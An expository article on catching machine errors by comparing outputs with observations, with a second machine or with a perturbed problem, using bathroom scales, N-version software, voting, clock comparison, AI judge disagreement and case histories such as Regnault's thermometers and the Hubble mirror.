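# Detecting machine error by cross-checking: comparison with observation, with a second machine, and with a slightly changed problem

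## Three comparisons that can expose a machine's error

Cross-checking means comparing a machine's report with something else that bears on the same question to find errors. A report is any claim in a machine's output, such as a gauge reading, a weather forecast, an AI model's answer, or a program's account of the steps it took. Laboratories cross-check their instruments, aircraft makers cross-check their sensors, and AI developers cross-check their models' answers. They need to do this because a wrong report usually looks just like a right one. A faulty thermometer, for example, displays a number as clearly as a working one. Inspecting the machine's inner workings often doesn't reveal the error either, especially in a modern AI model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings that nobody can read through and follow.

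A user can check a machine's report against an observation of the fact or a second machine's report, or change the problem slightly and see whether the answer changes as it should. A bathroom scale can illustrate all three checks.

### Checking a bathroom scale

A man who distrusts his scale can check it in three ways. He can put a known mass on it, such as a 20 kg gym plate, and read the dial. He can step on a second scale and compare the readings. Or he can stand on his own scale, pick up a 5 kg bag of potatoes and see whether the reading rises by 5 kg.

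One of these checks can catch an error in a real scale that another misses. Pendergast (2002), in *The Secret of Weight Management*, loaded four household scales with 10 kg weights. Two had a spring and a dial. The other two were digital and contained a strain gauge, a coil of fine wire whose electrical resistance changes when a loaded steel beam bends. He first measured the mass of one weight accurately, then compared the others with it on a pan balance.

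| Scale | Average error on a hard floor | Spread of repeated readings | Rise on thick carpet |
|---|---|---|---|
| EKS, dial | −5.6 ± 2.5% | ±0.2 kg | 10–12% |
| Hanson, dial | +0.34 ± 2.26% | ±0.2 kg | 10–12% |
| Hanson, digital | +0.16 ± 2.36% | ±0.2 kg | 0.3% |
| Salter, digital | −1.8 ± 2.4% | ±0.5 kg | 0.1% |

The EKS scale shows why a known mass is useful. If its average error holds at 70 kg, it will show about 66 kg for a man of that weight. He can weigh himself ten times and get the same figure to within 0.2 kg, so repetition won't reveal the error, but weighing a gym plate of known mass will.

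Carpet causes a different problem. On a dial scale, a 70 kg man weighed about 70 kg on the laboratory floor but 77 kg on thick-pile carpet. A second dial scale would probably read high as well, so the two would show roughly the same wrong weight. A strain-gauge scale on the same carpet would read close to 70 kg and expose the error. The strain gauge makes the difference, not the digital display. According to Pendergast, the first digital scales kept the dial scale's whole spring mechanism and only replaced the dial with an optically read wheel. Comparing one of those with a dial scale would, in effect, test the same mechanism twice.

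Adding the bag of potatoes would work less well here. If carpet inflates every reading by 10%, an extra 5 kg moves the dial by 5.5 kg, and the surplus 0.5 kg is barely visible on a dial that can be off by 0.2 kg at each reading. An extra 1 kg leaves a surplus of 0.1 kg, which is too small to notice. An extra load immediately reveals a dial that sticks, but if the only fault is a zero set 3 kg too high, added weight will never reveal it, because the reading still rises by the right amount.

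### Error, reference and calibration

A reading can be called wrong only by comparison with something else. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which maintains the international vocabulary of measurement, defines error as the measured value minus a reference value (JCGM, 2012). A *reference* is the observation, standard or answer key with which someone compares a report, and it may itself be wrong. Pendergast's weights were references for his scales, but he had checked most of them only against another weight, on a balance that had some error. The vocabulary calls this kind of chain a calibration hierarchy and states that uncertainty necessarily grows along it. Even a fully documented chain back to an international standard can contain a mistake.

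*Random error* is the part of an error that varies unpredictably from one repetition to the next, and averaging many readings reduces it. Averaging doesn't reduce *systematic error*, which recurs in the same direction. The EKS scale had little random error but a large systematic error, so a buyer who judged it by how closely its readings agreed would have thought it excellent.

*Calibration* is the usual remedy. The vocabulary defines it as first establishing how an instrument's readings relate to the values of known standards, then using that relation to turn later readings into measurements. Calibrating the EKS scale would mean loading it with known weights, finding that it reads about 5.6% low, and dividing its future readings by 0.944. JCGM separates calibration from adjustment because calibration doesn't require touching the mechanism. The definition also includes the words "under specified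 conditions", and *A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept* (Phillips, Estler and colleagues, 2001) particularly emphasizes these conditions. A correction the owner worked out on a bathroom floor will mislead him on a bedroom carpet.

A reference is easy to find for a bathroom scale, but science often has none. The philosopher Mitchell (2019) points out in *Instrumental Perspectivism* that nobody can look at the arrangement of atoms in a protein without a detecting device. If scientists have agreed on a standard technique, they can calibrate a new instrument by comparing it with that standard. Otherwise, they compare techniques that have different sources of systematic error, and each supports the other. Comparing with an observation therefore differs only in degree from comparing with a second machine, because an observation is very often the output of another instrument that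 people have better reason to trust on the point in question.

### What a difference can and cannot show

A little algebra covers all three comparisons. Let *x* be the fact, the man's actual weight, and let the scale read *x* + *a*, where *a* is its error. A reference or a second scale reads *x* + *b*. Subtracting one from the other gives

(*x* + *a*) − (*x* + *b*) = *a* − *b*.

The fact cancels, leaving only the difference between the errors. If the second reading comes from a good reference, *b* is close to zero, so the difference is a fair estimate of the scale's error. This comparison requires the fact, which may be costly, slow or impossible to get. A forecaster has to wait for tomorrow's weather, and people usually ask an AI model a question because they do not know the answer.

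With an ordinary second machine, *b* is as unknown as *a*. The user doesn't need access to the fact, but he learns less. A difference of 7 kg shows that the two errors are 7 kg apart, but not whether the first scale reads high, the second reads low, or both are off. This is the first of two limits on all cross-checking. A disagreement is a sign that something is wrong, but it doesn't show which side is wrong. Settling that requires further evidence, such as a test with the gym plate or the discovery that one of the scales is standing on carpet. Scientists have settled many such disputes between instruments, sometimes after years. Taking a vote is risky, because two dial scales and one strain-gauge scale on thick carpet would give a two-to-one majority for the wrong weight.

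The other limit is that agreement never rules out a shared error. If *a* − *b* is zero, the errors are equal, but both could be zero or both 7 kg.

The value of agreement between two machines depends on how their errors are related. Machines have *independent errors* if one machine's failure on a case makes the other's failure on it neither more nor less likely. They have *correlated errors* if they fail on the same cases more often than independence predicts. A case on which both fail is a *coincident failure*, whether or not they give the same wrong output. Machines with different makers, prices and power supplies can still have correlated errors, because they may share a design, a supplier, a textbook formula or a location. If the strength of the correlation is known, probability theory gives the chance of a coincident failure.

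Changing the problem compares a machine with itself. Adding a weight *d* to a scale should raise the reading by *d*. If the reading rises by some other amount, the discrepancy equals the error at the new load minus the error at the old one. Any error that is the same at both loads cancels, so this comparison does not detect a misplaced zero. It requires a known relation between the two problems, but not a second machine or the right answer to either problem. For example, rewording a question without changing its meaning should not change the answer. Doubling every price on a shopping list should double the total, and a user can check that a program's total doubles without adding up the list. Such a check is called a *perturbation test*. The change has to be large enough to show, as it was with the potatoes. JCGM sets the same requirement for measuring an instrument's sensitivity, which is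 the ratio of the change in the reading to the change in the thing measured.

Two sound scales rarely show the same number, so the user has to decide how large a difference counts as a disagreement. The vocabulary's rule for measurements starts from the standard uncertainty of each, which describes how widely its values may scatter. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are those uncertainties and the measurements are uncorrelated, the uncertainty of their difference is √(*u*₁² + *u*₂²). Treating the spreads of the Hanson and Salter digital scales, 0.2 kg and 0.5 kg, as standard uncertainties gives about 0.54 kg. A user who sets the limit at twice that figure would ignore a difference of half a kilogram and investigate one of 2 kg. For positively correlated measurements the expected difference is smaller, because errors that rise and fall together partly cancel in the subtraction. The difference may also exceed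 the limit when both scales are right, for example if the man drank a litre of water between the two weighings.

Any limit the user sets will lead to some mistakes. A *false alarm* is a flag on a correct report, and a *miss* is a wrong report that goes unflagged. With a given pair of scales, a tighter limit causes more false alarms and a looser one causes more misses. The right balance depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Chemists face the same choice when they state the smallest amount of a substance that a procedure can detect. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry recommends a default of 5% for both the chance of reporting a substance that is absent and the chance of overlooking one that is present.

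### Language models, benchmarks and AUROC

A language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots, writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and often picks one at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling, and it means the same question can get different answers. Greedy decoding removes this source of variation by always taking the most probable token.

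A user can take advantage of sampling by asking a model the same question many times. *Self-consistency* is the share of answers that agree with the most common one. If 18 out of 20 answers give the same date for a battle, the self-consistency is 90%. Like stepping off a scale and on again, repetition can reveal random error but not systematic error. A model that has picked up a wrong date from its training text may give that date 20 times out of 20. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, call cases in which a model is wrong but certain "confident errors" and argue that no measure of the model's own certainty can reveal them.

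Developers use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test questions with an answer key, to measure how often a model is right. GSM8K, for example, consists of arithmetic problems that take several steps to solve. Mitchell describes testing an algorithm against a benchmark as a classic case of calibration, and the answer key corresponds to the known weights. Like the weights, the key can be wrong, so a model can be marked wrong for a correct answer.

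Researchers can also use benchmarks to test the cross-checks themselves. Suppose a checking program gives every answer a suspicion score, for instance based on how strongly a second model disagrees with it. A researcher can use the answer key to see whether wrong answers tend to get higher scores than right ones. The usual measure is *AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of wrong answers that the check flags against the share of right answers that it flags by mistake, as the threshold for a flag moves from strict to lenient. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Chance would give a value of 0.5, and a value of 1 means that every wrong answer scores higher than every right one.

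If two wrong answers score 9 and 4, and three right answers score 5, 3 and 2, there are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer scores higher in every pair except 4 and 5, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC does not depend on a particular threshold, which makes it useful for comparing checks. It also does not depend on how common wrong answers are, so a check with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms if the model being checked is seldom wrong.

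### Wrong conclusions and unsound reasoning

A machine can also reach the right answer by a faulty process. Suppose a dial scale on thick carpet inflates readings by 10%, and its zero is set 7 kg too low. For a 70 kg man, it shows 77 minus 7, or exactly 70. A 70 kg reference mass would confirm the reading, and so would a good second scale. But if the man picks up 10 kg, the dial shows 81 instead of 80, which exposes the fault that the other two comparisons missed.

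Reasoning can fail in the same way. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. The result matches both the answer key and the answer of a second pupil who does the division properly. But if the first pupil strikes out the sevens in 17/74, the result is again 1/4, which is wrong. Sound steps can also lead to a wrong conclusion, as when a program correctly calculates a body-mass index from a weight of 77 kg that is inaccurate because the scale stood on carpet.

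The bad method does no harm to a user who needs only the value of 16/64, but it is a serious problem for one who plans to use it on a thousand other fractions, and checking the final answer to this one will not reveal it. When an AI model writes out its reasoning along with its answer, the user needs to check both, because a correct answer does not establish that the steps are valid or that the model followed them.

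## What agreement and disagreement prove: the probability

If two machines give different answers to a question that has only one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. The rate at which they disagree therefore sets a lower limit on the sum of their error rates, which a user can calculate without knowing any of the right answers. Agreement sets no upper limit, and a user can work out how strongly agreement suggests that an answer is right only by knowing how strongly the machines' errors are correlated.

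### What disagreement proves

Let *d* be the share of questions on which two machines disagree, and let *e*₁ and *e*₂ be their error rates. Every disagreement contains at least one error, so

*e*₁ + *e*₂ ≥ *d*,

and the worse machine must be wrong on at least *d*/2 of the questions. Suppose two programs read the postcodes on 1,000 letters and disagree on 120 of them. Together they have made at least 120 mistakes, so one of them has misread at least 60 postcodes. The argument doesn't assume anything about how the programs work or whether their errors are independent. It only requires each question to have exactly one right answer. Two different summaries of a book can both be good, so a difference between them proves nothing.

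The same counting works for more than two machines. If three machines give three different answers, at least two are wrong. In general, the number of wrong machines is at least the number outside the largest group that agrees.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, applies this kind of reasoning to language models that grade the work of other language models. In his example, GPT-4 and a panel of researchers each grade 25 pairs of chatbot answers, deciding whether the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. The two graders disagreed on 9 of the 25 pairs, or 36%, so the worse one must have been wrong on at least 18%. Measured against the votes of human experts, which Corrada-Emmanuel used as a reference, GPT-4 was wrong on 44% of the pairs and the panel on 40%. GPT-4's error rate was far above the 18% minimum mainly because the graders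 often made the same mistake. His counts imply that they agreed on a wrong grade for five or six of the other 16 pairs.

Corrada-Emmanuel turns the reasoning into an alarm. The user first sets a standard, for example that each grader must be right more than half the time on each of the three kinds of pair. A program goes through every possible mix of right answers and checks whether both graders could have met the standard, given the grades they gave. If no mix allows this, at least one grader has fallen short and the alarm goes off. The alarm never goes off when both graders meet the standard, but it can't identify which grader failed.

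The alarm can also miss failures, as his own example shows, although he reports that it goes off there. Suppose the right grades were 6 wins for the first answer, 14 for the second and 5 ties. His counts of who gave which grade are consistent with GPT-4 being right on 5, 10 and 5 of these, respectively, and the panel on 4, 14 and 3. Both would then be right more than half the time on every kind of pair, so a correctly calculated alarm would not go off. Yet both graders failed that standard when he compared them with the experts. A stricter standard would work better here. If the user requires both graders to be right on more than 82% of all pairs, their 36% disagreement proves that at least one does not meet the requirement.

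Corrada-Emmanuel notes that an answer key can go into the calculation as one more grader. If the alarm then goes off, either the key or the graders may be at fault.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose two machines answer multiple-choice questions with four options, and each is wrong on 10% of them. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 10% of 10%, or 1%, of the questions. If each machine also picks at random among the three wrong options when it errs, they will choose the same one in a third of those cases, and so agree on a wrong answer on about 0.33% of all questions.

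In a second pair, each machine is also wrong on 10% of questions, but both are wrong together on 6%, and they choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. They might have learned from the same faulty textbook. The table shows the expected results for each pair on 3,000 questions.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2,430 | 2,580 |
| Exactly one wrong | 540 | 240 |
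| Both wrong, with different answers | 20 | 72 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 10 | 108 |
| Disagreement rate | 18.7% | 10.4% |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Share of one machine's errors that the comparison catches | 97% | 64% |

The last row comes from the 300 questions that either machine gets wrong. With independent errors, the other machine gives the same wrong answer on 10 of them, so the comparison flags the remaining 290. With correlated errors, it flags only 192.

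The machines in the second, correlated pair are no more accurate than the independent ones, and an answer they agree on is about ten times as likely to be wrong. A user without an answer key would probably still prefer them, because the user sees only the disagreement rate and theirs is lower. When they do disagree, both are wrong 23% of the time, whereas one of the independent machines is nearly always right when that pair disagrees. A user who finds that one correlated machine is wrong and accepts the other's answer will therefore often accept another wrong answer.

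The number of possible answers also matters. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two machines that are both wrong always agree. Even with independent errors, the comparison would then catch 90% of one machine's errors instead of 97%. If the answer is a ten-digit number, two machines are very unlikely to give the same wrong answer by chance, so when they do, the errors usually have a shared cause.

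### Why separately built machines fail together

In N-version programming, several teams each write their own program, called a version, to the same specification without talking to each other. The finished system compares the versions' outputs or takes a vote. Engineers once hoped that programmers who worked independently would make independent mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this doesn't follow. They imagined a large population of programmers who could each write a program for the same task. For any input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of their programs that would fail on it, which is close to 0 for easy inputs and high for hard ones. They treated the teams in a real project as a random sample from this population.

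Suppose two versions come from the population independently. On a particular input *x*, each fails with probability θ(*x*), so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². In service the input is itself random, so the overall chance that both fail is the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs. Write E for this average. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies from input to input, is

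Var(θ) = E[(θ − E[θ])²] = E[θ²] − E[θ]².

Rearranging gives the joint failure rate:

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

E[θ]² is the failure rate of one version squared, which would be the probability that both versions fail if their failures were independent. The variance is the extra risk, and it is positive unless every input is equally difficult. Uneven difficulty is therefore enough to produce correlated errors, even if the teams never meet or share tools.

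Suppose θ is 0.1 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 on the rest. A single version then fails 1% of the time. If versions failed independently, two would fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The actual probability is 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001, ten times as high. If the first version fails, the input must come from the difficult tenth, so the chance that the second also fails rises from 1% to 10%.

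Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains the same effect with two pumps in an emergency cooling system. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the worst case, the conditions on a given day cause either all such pumps to fail or none, so the second pump adds no protection.

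The correlation depends on how much difficulty varies, not on how high it is. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with a pair of similar coins, where tails stands for failure. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally common. Overall, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25, so they fail often but almost independently. Reliable programs can be much further from independence because they work on nearly every input and fail on a few hard ones. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five inputs in which a single version fails with probability 0.0058. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together with probability of about 0.00003. In the example the probability is 0.0037, so adding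 a second version removes only about a third of the failures.

A program's structure can make failure more likely on some inputs than on others. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes programs that sound an alarm if any one of several conditions is true. A mistake in one condition shows up only when all the others are false, because otherwise the alarm sounds anyway. If two such programs receive the same input, their mistakes are therefore masked at the same times. If the other conditions are all false on a tenth of the inputs, the programs will fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent, even when the mistakes inside them occur independently.

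Eckhardt and Lee's result describes the average over all pairs that the population could produce, so a particular pair may do better or worse. For example, two versions might never fail on the same input. The result also counts every case in which both versions fail, including those in which their outputs differ. A comparison would still flag those cases, so the joint failure rate is an upper limit on the rate of undetected errors.

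### Building machines by different methods

Two teams may find different inputs difficult if they have to work in different ways. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to cover this. Let θ_A(*x*) be the chance that a program written by method A fails on input *x*, and θ_B(*x*) the chance for method B. The methods might use different programming languages or different ways of testing. The joint failure rate of one program of each kind is

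E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term is the covariance, which, unlike a variance, can be negative. It is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, two programs, one from each method, fail together less often than independent ones would. Suppose programs written by method A fail with probability 0.1 on one tenth of the inputs and never on the rest, and programs written by method B do the same on a different tenth. Each program fails 1% of the time, and the two never fail together, whereas independent programs with the same failure rates would do so 0.01% of the time.

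Using different methods can help even if the covariance is positive. The product of two numbers is never larger than the average of their squares, so θ_A θ_B can't exceed (θ_A² + θ_B²)/2 on any input. A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. If all-A and all-B pairs fail together equally often, a mixed pair does so no more often than either.

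Pairing programs from different methods can hurt if one method is much worse, even when their errors are independent. As before, a program from method A fails with probability 0.01, and two A programs fail together with probability 0.001. Now suppose programs from method B fail on 30% of inputs, with no inputs harder than others. The covariance is zero, so an A program and a B program have independent errors. But they fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003, three times as often as two A programs.

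Littlewood and colleagues point out that project managers seldom know enough to make this trade. A manager may have a rough idea that one programming language leads to fewer mistakes, but rarely knows which inputs those mistakes will affect. Littlewood and colleagues also advise against assuming a negative covariance in a real system, because nobody can currently justify that assumption in advance.

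### Taking a vote

With three or more machines, a user can accept the majority's answer. The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for this in his 1785 study of juries and assemblies. Suppose voters choose between two options, and each has the same chance of being right, greater than one half. If their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

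For three machines with an error rate *p*, the majority is wrong when exactly two or all three are wrong:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

With *p* = 0.1, this gives 2.8%, and with five machines the figure falls to 0.9%.

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, versions err independently on any one input, so Condorcet's theorem applies to each input separately. Adding versions to a majority vote lowers the error rate on inputs where θ, the probability that a version fails, is below one half, and raises it where θ is above one half. Suppose θ is 0.6 on a tenth of the inputs and 0.04 on the rest. A single version is wrong on 9.6% of inputs. A vote of three or five versions reduces this to 6.9%, but with seven it rises to 7.1%. As the number of versions grows further, the error rate approaches 10%, slightly worse than a single version's, because the majority eventually gets every easy input right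 and every hard one wrong.

Even if no input causes most of the versions to fail, correlation means that a vote needs more versions to be equally reliable. Eckhardt and Lee calculated an example in which a single version fails with probability 0.0002 and no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail. Five versions would be enough to bring the vote's failure rate below one in a billion if their errors were independent, but it would take 17 with the correlation that arises because some inputs are harder than others.

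The same mathematics applies to a vote among repeated answers from one language model, where θ is the chance that any one answer is wrong. On a yes-or-no question, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to match the answer the model usually gives, whether that answer is right or wrong.

Mixing methods does not always improve a vote. Littlewood and colleagues note that one can construct three equally reliable methods for which a vote of three versions, one from each method, fails more often than a vote of three versions built by the same method. A pair fails only when both versions fail, but a vote of three can fail when any two do. One input may be hard for methods A and B, another for B and C, and a third for A and C, and on each of these the two failing versions may outvote the other.

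### Finding the worse machine without a reference

Comparing three machines in pairs gives three differences, rather than the single difference from comparing two, and that can be enough to work out how accurate each machine is. People who build precise clocks have long used this approach, which they call the three-cornered hat. In *A Method for Estimating the Frequency Stability of an Individual Oscillator*, Gray and Allan (1974) used it for oscillators, the devices whose regular cycles a clock counts. It works even if the other oscillators are less stable than the one under test, so a laboratory can use it to check its best clock.

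Suppose three clocks, A, B and C, each gain or lose a slightly different amount of time every day. Let σ_A² be the variance of clock A's daily errors, and so on. If the errors are independent, the variance of the difference between two clocks is the sum of their variances:

σ_AB² = σ_A² + σ_B²,
σ_AC² = σ_A² + σ_C²,
σ_BC² = σ_B² + σ_C².

The laboratory can measure the three quantities on the left. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third leaves 2σ_A², so

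σ_A² = (σ_AB² + σ_AC² − σ_BC²)/2.

The formulas for B and C follow in the same way. If the variances of the differences are 5 for A and B, 10 for A and C, and 13 for B and C, then clock A has a variance of (5 + 10 − 13)/2 = 1. The variances of clocks B and C are 4 and 9, so the laboratory can rank its clocks without knowing the correct time.

The method can't detect an error that stays the same from day to day. A clock that gains exactly five seconds every day has no variance, so it looks perfect. The method also misses any error that all three clocks share.

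Errors that only two clocks share cause more trouble. Suppose clocks A and B both speed up when the room gets warmer. The variance of the difference between them might then fall from 5 to 2, while the variances of the other two differences stay the same. The formula now gives clock A a variance of (2 + 10 − 13)/2 = −0.5. A variance is an average of squares and can't be negative, so a negative result is a sign that the errors may be correlated, though it can also happen by chance if there are only a few readings. As *Three-Cornered Hat and Groslambert Covariance* (2018) points out, at most one of the three results can be negative. Any two of them add up to the measured variance of a difference, which can't be below zero.

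Positive results don't prove that the errors are independent. Take a good clock, A, with a variance of 1 and two poorer clocks, B and C, with variances of 4 each. If most of the error in B and C comes from the same source, the variance of the difference between them might be only 2, while the variance of the difference between A and each of them is 5. The formula then gives 4 for A and 1 for both B and C. Nothing looks wrong, but the laboratory would conclude that its best clock, A, is the worst of the three. Malkin (2013), in *A new approach to the assessment of stochastic errors*, discusses applying the method to catalogues of radio sources in the sky, where correlated data often make it fail. He considers reliable estimates of the correlations the key to using it.

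A similar calculation works for machines that answer yes-or-no questions. Two machines agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the share *a*₁₂ of questions on which machines 1 and 2 agree satisfies

2*a*₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂).

Three machines give three such equations for three unknown error rates. If machines 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (1 − 2*e*₁)² = 0.64. If machine 1 does better than chance, its error rate is 10%, and machines 2 and 3 have error rates of 20% and 30%. Platanios and two colleagues published agreement equations in 2014 that Corrada-Emmanuel names as a forerunner of his own work.

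These estimates are much more informative than the *d*/2 limit, but less safe. Suppose machine 1 is wrong on 10% of questions, and machines 2 and 3 are copies of each other that are wrong on 30%, independently of machine 1. The equations would give an error rate of 34% for machine 1 and 0% for both copies. The *d*/2 limit would imply only that either machine 1 or the copies are wrong on at least 17% of the questions, which is true of the copies.

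### The correlation has to come from measurement

Apart from the lower limit on error, all these results depend on how the machines' errors are related, which can't be worked out from the disagreement rate alone. The correlated pair in the table disagreed on 10.4% of questions. Two machines with independent errors would disagree equally often if each were wrong on about 5.4% of questions. But their agreed answers would be wrong about 0.1% of the time, compared with 4% for the correlated pair.

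In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that 42 language models gave to written work with scores from people. They wanted to find out whether the models' agreement reflected the quality of the work or shared blind spots.

A user can do this on a small scale by checking a random sample of agreed answers against a reference. If 4% of agreed answers are wrong, a sample of 200 will contain about 8 errors. If only 0.1% are wrong, it will probably contain none. Checking only the disagreements would miss the errors that both machines share.

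Sampling is impractical when failures must be extremely rare. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers three versions of a control program that run once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any run. The system fails if two or more versions fail on the same run. If their errors are independent, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be from zero to about 1%.

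Testing can't easily narrow this range. To show that the system is reliable enough, engineers must show that each pair of versions fails together no more often than the whole system may fail. That takes as much testing as measuring the system directly. Butler and Finelli calculate that one copy of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in a ten-hour flight would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. With ten copies running at once, the average wait would still be more than 100,000 years.

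Engineers might instead measure the correlation between less reliable programs, which fail often enough to study, and assume it stays the same as the programs improve. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, found opposite trends in data from two sets of programs. In one set, voting generally brought a larger improvement when the individual programs were more reliable, and in the other it brought a smaller one.

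## Case histories: scientific instruments that disagreed

Scientists have had to find out which side was wrong in disputes over thermometers, a space telescope's mirror, a neutrino detector and weather satellites. The quickest answer took five months, and part of the satellite dispute is still open after more than three decades.

### Regnault's thermometers

A nineteenth-century thermometer maker marked the freezing and boiling points of water on the tube and divided the distance between them into 100 equal degrees. The scale was accurate only if the fluid expanded by the same amount for every degree. To check this, a physicist needed the true temperature at other points on the scale, which he could get only from a thermometer he already trusted.

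Mercury and air were the main competing thermometer fluids. Mercury and air thermometers agreed at 0°C and 100°C, where makers had calibrated them, but when an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury one read about 10°C higher. Supporters of each fluid defended it with a theory of heat. In the 1770s, Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water in known proportions, calculated how warm each mixture should be, and found that mercury thermometers came closest to his figures. But he assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature, and nobody could check that assumption without a reliable thermometer.

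The philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) how the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers in the 1840s without first settling which fluid expanded evenly. Regnault checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, a property he called comparability. He could do this in a bath of hot oil without knowing how hot the oil was.

According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026), which draws on Chang, changing the kind of glass could shift a mercury thermometer's reading by more than 5°C at high temperatures. Changing the density of the air in an air thermometer changed its reading by at most about 0.3°C.

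The type of glass in a thermometer matters because the reading depends on how much more the fluid expands than the bulb. Mercury expands only about seven times as much as glass, so slightly uneven expansion of the bulb visibly affects the reading. Air expands roughly 150 times as much, which makes the choice of glass far less important.

Mercury doesn't expand evenly either, at least by the measurements of the time. The Encyclopaedia Britannica of 1860, citing Regnault, reported that mercury expanded by one part in 55.08 between 32°F and 212°F, and by one part in 54.01 between 392°F and 572°F, or about 2% more. But measuring this requires another thermometer to mark off the intervals. The figures show that mercury and that thermometer expand differently, and someone who trusted mercury could have blamed the other thermometer.

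Regnault's test avoided this circularity. He had no reason to prefer one kind of glass to another, so a 5°C spread counted against the whole type of thermometer. But the test could not show that a type was correct, because all air thermometers might have shared an error. Regnault reduced this risk by varying the density of the air instead of building identical copies. If the expansion of air had depended strongly on its density, the readings would have disagreed. He would still have missed an error that was the same at every density, so Mapping Ignorance credits him only with showing that the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals.

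Better evidence came from theory. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance. In the 1850s he and James Joule estimated from experiments on flowing gases that an air thermometer departed only slightly from that scale. Physicists had known that mercury and air thermometers disagreed for about thirty years before Regnault published his results in 1847.

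### The Hubble mirror

The main mirror of the Hubble Space Telescope is 2.4 metres across and hard to test because its surface has to differ slightly from part of a sphere. The manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, used a null corrector, a set of lenses or mirrors that shapes a beam of light so that a mirror with the right curve reflects it as a sphere would. The returning light then forms straight, evenly spaced stripes called fringes. If the fringes bend, either the mirror or the null corrector has the wrong shape.

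NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), from an inquiry led by Lew Allen, describes three test devices. The errors below are averages over the reflected light, given in waves. One wave is 632.8 nanometres, the wavelength of the red test laser.

| Device | Use | Result | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective null corrector | Guided the final polishing and the final test | Mirror matched it to within 0.014 wave | One lens was 1.3 mm out of place |
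| Inverse null corrector | Imitated a perfect mirror, to help align the reflective corrector | Bent fringes | Accurate to better than 0.14 wave |
| Refractive null corrector | Guided the early polishing and later measured the curvature at the centre | Bent fringes, equivalent to 0.4 wave | Accurate to 0.02 wave |

The reflective corrector had made a badly shaped mirror look nearly perfect. The mirror's true error was about 0.4 wave (0.00025 mm), ten times the permitted amount.

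The other two devices showed bent fringes by February and May 1981. Perkin-Elmer's optical staff blamed the inverse corrector's fringes on a spacing error in its own lenses, and dismissed the refractive corrector's because they considered that device less precise. They called the reflective corrector "certified" and the other two "uncertified", although the inquiry found no record that anyone had certified it. Nobody remeasured the spacing of the reflective corrector's parts after assembly. Allen told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that senior staff had dismissed the warnings, blaming faulty test equipment.

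Their suspicion had some basis. The inquiry found that a design error in the inverse corrector did bend its fringes slightly, though far too little to explain what the staff saw. Independent consultants also thought the reflective corrector was the logical choice if Perkin-Elmer relied on only one. The mistake was to treat the less precise device as useless. A device accurate to 0.02 wave can't confirm the 0.01 wave accuracy the company wanted, but it can easily detect an error of 0.4 wave.

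The results from all three devices also strongly suggested which one was wrong. One test compared the inverse corrector with the reflective one, and the other compared the refractive corrector with a mirror that opticians had polished to match the reflective one. A single fault in the reflective corrector would explain the bent fringes in both tests. Otherwise, the other two correctors, which had different designs, had to be wrong by matching amounts. Rodney's companion report on quality control, *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned*, includes the consultants' conclusion that a proper cross-check would have revealed discrepancies "too large to ignore".

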